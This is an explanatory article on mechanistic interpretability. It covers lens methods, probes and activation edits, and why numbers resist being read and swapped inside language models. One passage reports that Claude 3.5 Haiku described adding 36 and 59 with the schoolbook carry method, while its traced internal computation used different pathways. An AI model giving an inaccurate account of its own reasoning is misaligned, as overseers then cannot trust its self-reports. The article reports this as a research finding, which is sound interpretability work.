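# Why numbers are hard to read and change inside language models

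## How researchers read and change a model's unspoken steps

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its output by examining the network's internals as well as its behaviour. Much of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular the steps that a model never writes down. When a question takes two or three steps, a model can often give the answer in its very next word. Researchers have methods for reading these steps from the network's internal state and for changing them while the model is running. Both are difficult with numbers, although some studies recover a computed sum from inside a model with high accuracy. In other studies, editing a number leaves the answer unchanged.

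### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2). At each token position, the model holds a vector called the activation, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B). The activation passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what the position already holds.

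Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output, so the activation is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the token starts with. After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ (the unembedding matrix) turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

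An intermediate is a value or concept that a model works out on the way to its answer but does not write down. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, a model can first work out *spider*, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Similarly, to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, it can work out 21 and then 42. Both prompts come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. A model could in principle have memorised the spider sentence with its answer, so researchers have to check whether the intermediate is there.

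### Reading an activation

A reader is any method that turns an activation into a statement about its content. The simplest is the logit lens, in use since 2020. It applies the output matrix early, to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U h_\ell)$$

The method produces a ranked list of tokens and needs no training or labelled data. But it assumes that a middle layer represents information in the same coordinates as the last layer, which is roughly true near the end of the network and a poor approximation in earlier layers.

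In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens on GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers, with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". Number tokens began to gain probability around layer 9. The correct sum emerged only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer. When the sum was below 100, it usually ranked first by layer 34. The model may add late, or the sum may be in the activation much earlier, in coordinates that the output matrix cannot pick up. The logit lens alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

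The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an attempt to fix this. Nudge the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ a little, and the nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that position and at every later one. For a small nudge the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, though: what the activation generally disposes the model to say, and what this particular prompt happens to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text:

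$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then let this one matrix stand in for all the layers after $\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula is the same as the logit lens. The J-lens shows *spider* at the middle layers on the web-spinning prompt, and 21, 42 and 49, in that order, on the arithmetic prompt.

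The J-lens needs no labels either, only text and access to the model's gradients. It assumes that an average linear response is a fair substitute for the real layers, which are nonlinear and respond differently to each prompt. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show little but the next token. It can only name things that have their own token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If the vocabulary splits the word and only "photo" appears in the lens, nobody can tell which word it belongs to. Another correction, the tuned lens, trains an adjustment for each layer so that the list from an early layer matches the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, which makes it poorly suited to studying those steps.

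The J-lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction in activation space, called its J-lens vector. The J-space is the part of an activation that can be expressed as a sum of a few of these vectors with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allowed up to 25 vectors, and the J-space then accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. So most of what a model represents at any moment lies outside the J-space, and that may well include some of its arithmetic.

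A linear probe works differently. A researcher picks a quantity in advance, say a person's year of birth, collects activations for thousands of prompts where the right value is known, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$$

so that $\hat{y}$ comes as close to that value as possible ($g$ does nothing when the target is a number and is a softmax when it is a category). The probe assumes that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover the quantity. It does not depend on the vocabulary at all, and can return 1947.3 if that is the best estimate, which is a real advantage with numbers. The price is supervision: a probe needs labels, and it finds only what somebody thought to look for.

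A probe may also learn the wrong thing. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a probe that always predicts the position of a red mug because the mug was the only target in its training data. One standard safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give the examples random labels and test the same kind of probe on them. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a small nonlinear probe for the colours of objects had the right token in its top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time across six models. It scored 88 to 99 per cent on the control labels, so the first result was not evidence that the probe had found colour information in the models.

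### Changing an activation

To find out whether a model uses what a reader finds, researchers change the activation partway through and let the computation run on.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction can be a J-lens vector, a probe's weights, or the difference between average activations in two kinds of text. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that somebody might have implanted a thought in its activations. They then added the J-lens vector for *lightning* while Claude was processing the question, and Claude reported lightning.

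Ablation takes a direction out. For a probe with weights $w$ the operation is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and the question is what the model can no longer do afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers removed the strongest J-space contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers. A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. As Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in a second place.

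Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. Baeumel and colleagues ran GPT-NeoX-20B on sums such as 78 + 62 and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a run on 78 − 62. At layer 14 this cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30 per cent, which suggests that the layer carries information about the plus sign to where the model forms its answer. The lens-coordinate swap is a narrower edit that exchanges the activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors and leaves everything else unchanged. Swapping *spider* for *ant* changes Claude's answer to the web-spinning prompt from 8 to 6.

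### Decodable and controllable

Information is decodable if a stated reader can recover it from activations at a stated accuracy. It is controllable if intervening on it changes the output as the new value requires. Each property can occur without the other, so showing that information is decodable doesn't show that it is controllable. Anthropic compares a concept that is only decodable to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

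In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" for 8,000 people and fitted probes for birth year at layer 8. They then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the component from a donor born in a different decade, such as the 1980s instead of the 1920s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The ordinary least-squares probe read birth years most accurately, but editing along its direction left the squared error against the donor's decade at 13.7, the same as with no edit. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, read birth years less accurately, but editing along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained on the outcomes of the interventions reduced it to 6.4.

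The explanation is in the weight that such a probe gives to each principal direction of the activations,

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with birth year, $\sigma^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a trace of accidental correlation. The probe then leans on directions that the model ignores. Emneby and colleagues scored their probes on the same examples they had fitted them to, which flatters the least-squares probe as a reader, though it does nothing to rescue it as a handle. And 6.4 is not a triumph. It still means a typical miss of about two and a half decades.

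Activations can also influence a model's answer when researchers can barely read them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) looked at image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the image patches showing the objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the same patches, but they had no influence on the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested vectors that make a model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. The logit lens could read the vectors for 61 of the 72 combinations of model and task, but no method in the study could read the vectors for five of the others.

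The effect of replacing a model's internal state can depend on when the new state was taken, as well as on its direction. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) tested small looped transformers, which run the same few layers repeatedly, on chains of lookups. They replaced a token's state with the same token's state from two loops later, after the model had already used it. At one late step, accuracy dropped to 9.4 per cent. It recovered to 93.8 per cent when they added back a single direction, which they interpret as marking whether content is still available or already used. An activation can apparently hold the right content in a form that the next step no longer uses.

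A failed intervention is therefore ambiguous. The model may not use the information, or the researcher may have edited the wrong direction, or the right direction at the wrong layer. In the birth-year case, earlier work had shown that a usable direction exists, so Emneby and colleagues could attribute the failure to the probe. Researchers usually lack such evidence. A successful intervention is stronger evidence, but it can work through an unintended pathway, and it does not explain the whole mechanism.

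### How numbers become tokens

Both lenses give their results as tokens, and a number may take more than one token. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it, splits numbers differently in different model families. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models split numbers into single digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counted the tokens for 9, 10, 99 and 100. Llama-3 uses one token for each number, Gemma and Qwen use one per digit, and Mistral and Phi use one per digit plus one for a leading space.

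When a number has more than three digits, the value of a token can depend on the number's length. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, as *IGC* (2025) describes, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 then stands for 12,300, while in 123456 it stands for 123,000. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits the same way, and *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that this caused problems in arithmetic.

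How a number is split into tokens also changes what the model has to compute. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) contrasts a model that takes in 347 as one token with Gemma 2, which takes in 3, 4 and 7 separately. The first model must produce a whole three-digit answer in one pass through its layers, while Gemma 2 needs to produce only the next digit in each pass. The split can also affect what the model learns about numbers. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on six-digit addition with a three-digit tokenizer learned to store a number's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in a form that a linear probe could read. When the tokenizer represented most six-digit numbers as single tokens, the probes could not read these remainders.

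Numbers are awkward to read and change with lenses. In a model that reads digit by digit, 21 has no token, so it has no J-lens vector to find or swap. A model that does have a token for 21 may still have several tokens for the same quantity, just as "7" and "seven" are separate entries in its vocabulary. Numbers also have close neighbors that can appear alongside them in the J-lens list, unlike a word such as *spider*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, the list contained *forty*, but also 39, 41, 43, *thirty* and *fifty*.

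The expected trouble with numbers does appear in experiments. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words for others of the same kind, and the model's answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps between countries worked most reliably, while swaps between number words worked poorly. Yet the same lens revealed 21 and 42 in the middle of a calculation. Are numbers harder to read and change with these tools than other content is, and if so, why?

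## The experiment in which number words could not be swapped

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported 192 swaps, in which swapping country names worked almost every time and swapping number words never did. They wanted to know whether the J-space acts as a global workspace in a language model, and had no special interest in numbers. Global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, holds that the brain has a small shared store whose contents many separate processes can use. If the J-space plays that part, one J-lens vector should be able to supply the input for many different operations.

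### The 192 trials

They wrote prompts to be completed with different facts about the same word, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". In every prompt they made the same edit, a lens-coordinate swap between *France* and *China* at every token position and across a band of middle layers. The model gave China's capital, language and continent, so three different computations had all taken the new country from one vector.

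The full experiment used four categories of word (countries, months, animals and number words) and four questions, or functions, for each category. Each of a category's four words could be replaced by any of the other three, which gives 12 trials per function, 48 per category and 192 in all. A trial counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new word became the model's most likely next token.

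The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, about 40 per cent. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, and number-word swaps in none of 48. Months and animals produced the other 34 successes in 96 trials. Months did better than animals, which rarely worked, so number words had the worst results but were not the only category that did poorly. The method worked more often elsewhere in the same paper. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped unspoken intermediates like *spider* in 50 two-step factual prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its top answer as intended 70 per cent of the time.

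When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original word, and the answer for the new word often appeared further down its list of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the edit pushed the activation in the right direction but not far enough, so they doubled the edit's strength. Successes rose from 76 to 101.

Countries had only six failures left to fix, so at least 19 of the 25 additional successes must have come from the other categories. Those may not have included any number words, because months and animals had 62 failures between them, enough to account for the whole gain. A candidate's place in the list is also weak evidence by itself, because a plausible wrong answer can rank high before anyone edits the activation.

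All 48 trials failed. If they were independent, that would put the true success rate below about 6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But they are not independent, because they share the same four number words and four functions. Each word is either the source or the target in 24 of the 48 trials, so a problem with one word could cause half of the failures.

### Workspace loading

To find out why some swaps failed, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each word was present in the J-space before any edit. They call this its workspace loading, and compute it as the average cosine similarity between the activation $h$ and the word's J-lens vector $v_s$:

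$$\text{loading}(s) = \text{mean}\left(\frac{h \cdot v_s}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_s\rVert}\right)$$

The average covers two positions in an ordinary run of the model, the word itself and the position where the model produces its answer. A loading of 1 would mean that the activation points exactly along the word's vector, and a loading of 0 would mean that the activation has no component along that vector.

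The loading of the original word predicted well whether a swap would succeed. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest. A word can appear in the prompt and still have a low loading because the J-lens picks up only what a model is disposed to say, and a model can use a word without being disposed to say it.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the number-word result. The model may compute over small integers outside the workspace, or it may hold the number in the workspace but along a direction that differs from the J-lens vectors of the number tokens. Words that span several tokens are the obvious case of this mismatch, but it can also occur for a word with its own token. They list the mismatch as a general limitation of the lens and expect it to explain some of their failed interventions.

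These interpretations have different consequences for editing numbers. If the model's working representation is only misaligned with the token vectors, a researcher who found the right direction could change the answers to all four number functions with one swap. If the model computes outside the workspace, there may be no shared direction, and each function may take the number from a different place.

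### What the swap does to an activation

Whether the failed swaps favour either reading depends on what the edit does, which a few lines of algebra make clear. Let $v_s$ be the J-lens vector of the source word (the one in the prompt) and $v_t$ that of the target word. Gurnee and colleagues put the two side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

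Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It finds the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ of the two vectors that together come closest to reproducing $h$. The operation $\sigma$ exchanges these two amounts. Writing out the change gives

$$V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right) = (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

So the swap always moves the activation along the line from one word's vector to the other's, and the difference between the two amounts determines how far.

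Now suppose that both vectors have length 1. Let $r = v_s \cdot v_t$ be their overlap, and let $b_s = v_s \cdot h$ and $b_t = v_t \cdot h$ be the activation's projections onto them. Because the vectors overlap, each projection also picks up some of the other word:

$$b_s = c_s + r\,c_t, \qquad b_t = r\,c_s + c_t$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $b_s - b_t = (1 - r)(c_s - c_t)$, and the shift becomes

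$$\Delta = \frac{b_s - b_t}{1 - r}\,(v_t - v_s)$$

Since $v_t \cdot (v_t - v_s) = 1 - r$, this raises the projection onto the target's vector by exactly $b_s - b_t$, from $b_t$ to $b_s$. The projection onto the source's vector falls from $b_s$ to $b_t$. The swap has exchanged the two projections, as intended. The vector $v_t - v_s$ has length $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, so the length of the whole shift is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = |b_s - b_t|\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-r}}$$

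In this example with invented figures, an activation has length 1 and the overlap is $r = 0.5$, which makes the square root equal to 2. If a strongly loaded word has a projection of 0.30 and its replacement has 0.05, the swap moves the activation by 0.50, half its length. If a weakly loaded word has a projection of 0.06 and its replacement again has 0.05, the swap moves the activation by 0.02. The first edit is 25 times the size of the second, even though the procedure and nominal strength are the same. Doubling the strength of the smaller edit only brings it to 0.04.

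The swap can even push the activation further towards the original word. This happens when the replacement starts with the larger projection, which makes $b_s - b_t$ negative. Doubling the strength then doubles the push in the wrong direction. This could plausibly happen with number words, because the J-lens can list a number's neighbours alongside the number, as it did when Claude counted the characters in a line.

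J-lens vectors can differ in length, and when they do, the swap does not exchange the projections exactly, but small coordinates still produce a small shift. The formula also covers only one position at one layer, while the experiment edited every position in a band of layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe their swap as clamped, presumably because a second plain exchange at the next layer would undo the first. Many small edits can add up, so the size of a single shift is only a rough guide to the strength of the whole intervention.

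### A weak test of either reading

Workspace loading is the projection $b_s$ divided by the length of the activation, then averaged over positions. The same projection sets the size of the swap, so words with a higher loading usually receive a larger edit. It is therefore unsurprising that loading predicts success. The correlation would appear even if the model used every word in the same way and a swap only had to be large enough to succeed.

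This is why the zero for number words is consistent with both readings. The number tokens' J-lens vectors will have low loadings whether the model computes over integers outside the workspace or uses a workspace direction that those vectors miss. In both cases, the swap barely changes the activation, and the model continues with the original number.

A fairer test would use edits of the same size for every word, as Gurnee and colleagues did in a different experiment. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. They built a vector for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. They then rescaled all the edits to the same magnitude and compared how often each one brought the new concept into the model's top five answers. The J-space part did so in 59 per cent of trials, although it typically made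 up only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance. The remainder did so in 5 per cent, and pure J-lens vectors in 88 per cent.

The same comparison on the four number functions would be much more informative than the original zero. If a push as large as the ones that work for countries changed the answers, later layers must be able to take a number from its token's vector, although the low loading would still suggest that they normally get it from somewhere else. If even a push that large did nothing, both readings would remain possible, but the size of the edit could no longer explain the result.

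### Swaps that come too late

Swaps of ordinary words can fail because they are made at the wrong layer, a reason that neither reading includes. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing activations, describes a model that completes pairs of antonyms, such as answering *due* when given *undue*. Swapping *undue* for *rural* at four times the normal strength makes it answer *urban*, but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens shows only formatting tokens for either word, and the swap fails. From layer 21 onwards, the model has already passed the relevant information from the word to later tokens, so changing the word has no effect.

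For another pair, *comfortable* and *unfold*, the swap fails at every layer. *Comfortable* first appears in the lens's top five at layer 23, after the later tokens have used the word. The information must be in the activation before that, or the model could not answer. *MicroLens* shows this for a pair of countries by copying the whole activation instead of swapping two coordinates. Replacing the activation for Russia with the one for Japan changes the answer from *Moscow* to *Tokyo* at every layer up to 21.

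Something similar could happen with number words. If their J-lens vectors become active only after information about the number has spread to the rest of the prompt, a swap along those vectors will come too late. In the 192 trials, Gurnee and colleagues reduced this risk by also editing the later positions. But if those positions already contain the answer and no longer contain the number, swapping numbers there will change little. Copying whole activations between prompts with different number words, one layer at a time, would show when the model uses the number, and the lens could then show whether the number is readable by that point.

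### One model family and a few small integers

The experiment is narrow. Gurnee and colleagues report their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default and repeat the main ones only on other Claude models. Each category has four words, and the number words are small integers that the model can read directly in the prompt. A model may well treat six-digit numbers, or numbers it has just calculated, differently.

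Other researchers have since applied the lens to models with public weights. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation that runs on a laptop, covers four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. Its Jacobians agree with direct numerical perturbations to within 1 or 2 per cent. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fits the lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images, and finds a broad division between early and late layers even when it fits the lens on a single prompt. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the lens to several versions of Olmo-3-7B, strictly to describe what an activation disposes the model to say, and warns that the lens's lists are no evidence that the model uses the information. These results suggest that the lens can be used on other models, but they don't show whether number words can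 be swapped.

The main test in *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how well the lens recovers the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens lost the comparison at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude, where the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediates and at changing answers through swaps. Poor next-token prediction is therefore weak evidence about the J-lens's value for editing.

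The number trials would be easy to repeat, since Gurnee and colleagues released their code and the prompts for the experiments. A repeat on an open model could also report the size of every edit, which would show whether an edit failed because it was too small or because it was in the wrong direction. There is already reason to doubt that J-lens vectors for numbers are useless in general, because swaps in the same paper changed the model's answer when it had silently counted the characters in a line and when it was partway through a calculation.

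## The view that models compute with numbers outside the readable format

Language models may develop dedicated circuits for numerical tasks that they meet often in training, which could explain why the 48 number-word swaps failed while other number swaps worked. Such a circuit can pass a quantity from layer to layer in any form that its next stage can use, even one that doesn't resemble the vector for *seven*. The model would need the shared, nameable format only for unusual uses of a number, such as reporting it or answering an odd follow-up question. Gurnee and colleagues offered this as one of two explanations for the failed swaps, and some of the best evidence for it comes from another experiment in their paper.

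### Counting characters without naming a number

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to determine at each word whether the next one still fits. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the model must count the characters in the current line, subtract the count from the line width, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. It must also infer the width from the earlier line breaks. Even very small models learn some of this. In earlier work that sorted a model's skills into clusters, predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was among the top 400 clusters for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

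Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages of this kind with three different tasks: continue the text, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count when written as a word. They then applied a swap at every token position that mapped each number in the forties to its counterpart in the sixties. The results for one passage were:

| Task | Number tokens near the top of the J-lens list | Normal output | Output after the swap |
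|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | At no position | Line break at about the right column | Same line break |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The other eleven passages followed the same pattern. Claude did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Number tokens were essentially absent while it continued the text and most common when it had to find the first letter, although it never wrote a number in that task. The swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but did not change the line breaks.

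All three tasks require the count, so whether a number appears in the lens depends on how the model has to use it. In a further experiment that supports this, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The J-lens list showed *arithmetic* and *math*, then *nine*, then *seven* at successively later layers, while Claude wrote only the sentence. Without that instruction, the target numbers almost never appeared.

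The counting experiment also shows that numbers can be swapped, so the 48 failures don't reflect a general rule. It is less clear how precisely they can be swapped, because the counterpart of 46 is 66 but Claude answered 65. The first-letter question can't detect an error this small, since every number in the sixties starts with S. The lens often lists several neighbouring numbers together, so the edit may have moved the whole group into the sixties without setting the last digit.

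The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they look, because no number token was active and the swap had almost nothing to exchange. More importantly, Claude breaks lines in the right place while the lens lists no numbers, so the information must be in the activations in a form the lens does not pick up. That form could belong to a dedicated circuit, or it could just be a way of encoding numbers that doesn't match any single token's vector.

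A parallel experiment on languages separates these possibilities better. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight passages, each in an identifiable language, and swapped the language's name for another. When they swapped Spanish for *French* on a Spanish passage, Claude named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The language names appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so this time the swap had something to change in the routine tasks, but it didn't affect their results.

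The counting experiment has no such condition, but researchers could add one by telling Claude to keep the character count in mind while it wraps lines. If a swap then changed the count Claude reports but not where it breaks the line, that would be much stronger evidence of a separate circuit for numbers.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier model, adds two-digit numbers. They trained a separate network to break the model's computation into features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable property. They then mapped which features activate which others. The study did not use the J-lens.

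For 36 + 59, the map shows two parallel pathways. One works with rough sizes. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other pathway handles only the last digits, using what is in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

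Neither pathway is enough by itself, because many numbers end in 5 and the rough estimate of 92 is wrong. Together they give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the method works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have failed because it is closer to 85 than to 95.

Until the pathways meet, the map has no feature for 95. Reading out number tokens at that stage might give several numbers around 92, several that end in 5, or nothing clear. Editing an operand is also awkward, because changing 59 to 73 would mean changing a rough size in one pathway and a last digit in the other. An edit that reached only one pathway would produce a wrong answer or no change.

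The researchers also asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But their map of the model's computation in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the map for the sum alone. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. This fits the idea that the model cannot report on some of its computation. A wrong explanation is only indirect evidence, though, because a model could also misdescribe steps that a lens can read.

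The feature for 6 + 9 was also active far outside arithmetic exercises, where it helped to predict end times in a table of astronomical measurements and publication years in academic citations. For a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model correctly predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A number outside the nameable format can therefore still be controlled if the edit changes a property that the circuit uses.

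Dedicated circuits may also explain some of the numbers that appear in the lens. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying 9 by default, but when the context shows that more steps follow, they also feed the multiplication. An intermediate like 9 could appear in the lens because of that push alone, even if the multiplication takes its input from elsewhere. So finding 21 and 42 in the lens during a longer calculation doesn't refute the view. Successfully swapping such a number is stronger evidence against it.

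### A bag of heuristics

An older study of individual neurons reached a similar conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

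Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From layer 16 on, the MLP layers at that position produce the answer. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(h \cdot k_i)$$

The vector $k_i$ determines which activations neuron $i$ responds to, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $u_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance.

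Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. Some respond when an operand or the result lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a particular remainder after division or contains certain digits, and others when the two operands are equal. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and so helps produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. They matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type of heuristic.

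Suppose that two more neurons, invented for this example, are also active. One raises the scores of all numbers from 140 to 160, and the other raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets an increase from all three neurons, while 148, 168 and 178 each get an increase from two. If the increases are equal, 158 ends up with the highest score, although no neuron raises the score of 158 alone.

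To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On problems where the heuristic should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It fell less on other problems. The model could often still answer because other heuristics supported the same result. Accuracy fell much more when they switched off neurons from several heuristics that apply to the same problem. The model's mistakes are also consistent with this explanation. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

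This mechanism could explain why a lens-coordinate swap fails. The swap shifts the activation from the source word's J-lens vector towards the target's, which changes the input of neuron $i$ by

$$(c_s - c_t)\,(v_t - v_s)\cdot k_i$$

If a neuron detects a range or a remainder through directions unrelated to those two vectors, the dot product is close to zero and the neuron's output barely changes. A swap could also affect some neurons and miss others, so the model promotes both the old and the new answer. That might be why the new answer often ranked further down the list in failed trials, though an edit that was too weak would have the same effect.

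Later work suggests that models also use these neurons when a calculation isn't written as a bare equation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and their activations could often be transplanted from one format to another. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the shared neurons tended to follow the same types of heuristic in each format.

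Naganna and colleagues also list several competing accounts of how models do arithmetic, including the two-pathway explanation, symbolic pattern matching and geometric codes for numbers. Some of these overlap. Neurons for ranges and remainders have much the same function as the rough-size and last-digit pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and circular number codes could supply the remainders. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose categories humans can recognise. Their evidence comes only from models with multi-digit tokens, and they caution that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

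Other evidence suggests that a model can use an operand that never becomes visible as a token. Baeumel and colleagues applied the logit lens after each attention layer of GPT-NeoX-20B while it added two numbers. The first operand was the top-ranked token at some layer in 49 per cent of the sums, and the second in 45 per cent. Only one of the two reached the top in 64 per cent of the sums, which implies that both did in only about 15 per cent. Because the model generally adds well, Baeumel and colleagues infer that it holds the other operand implicitly and transforms it into the result. However, a different method of reading the layers might have found the operand that the logit lens missed.

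### Hidden working and readable results

Even in the bag-of-heuristics account, the result ends up in one place. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe to choose among 1,000 possible answers. From layer 16 onward, it identified the correct one with high accuracy from the last position, but not from any other. Naganna and colleagues also found that the answer becomes readable at the last position in all three formats.

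This is compatible with a computation spread over hundreds of neurons. Each neuron adds its output to the residual stream, so a probe can read the total even if no neuron represents the whole number. Many of the neurons also write in a format that the logit lens can read. When Nikankin and colleagues applied the lens to these neurons' outputs, the highest-ranked tokens were plausible results of the calculation. Neurons that respond to only one operand often write information for later layers instead.

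The view therefore has to be limited to the calculation itself, which may be hidden from a lens. The result is readable by the time the model has to write it. Single-step sums can't show what happens to an intermediate result that the model uses but never writes, because their only result is the answer.

### Routine and unfamiliar calculations

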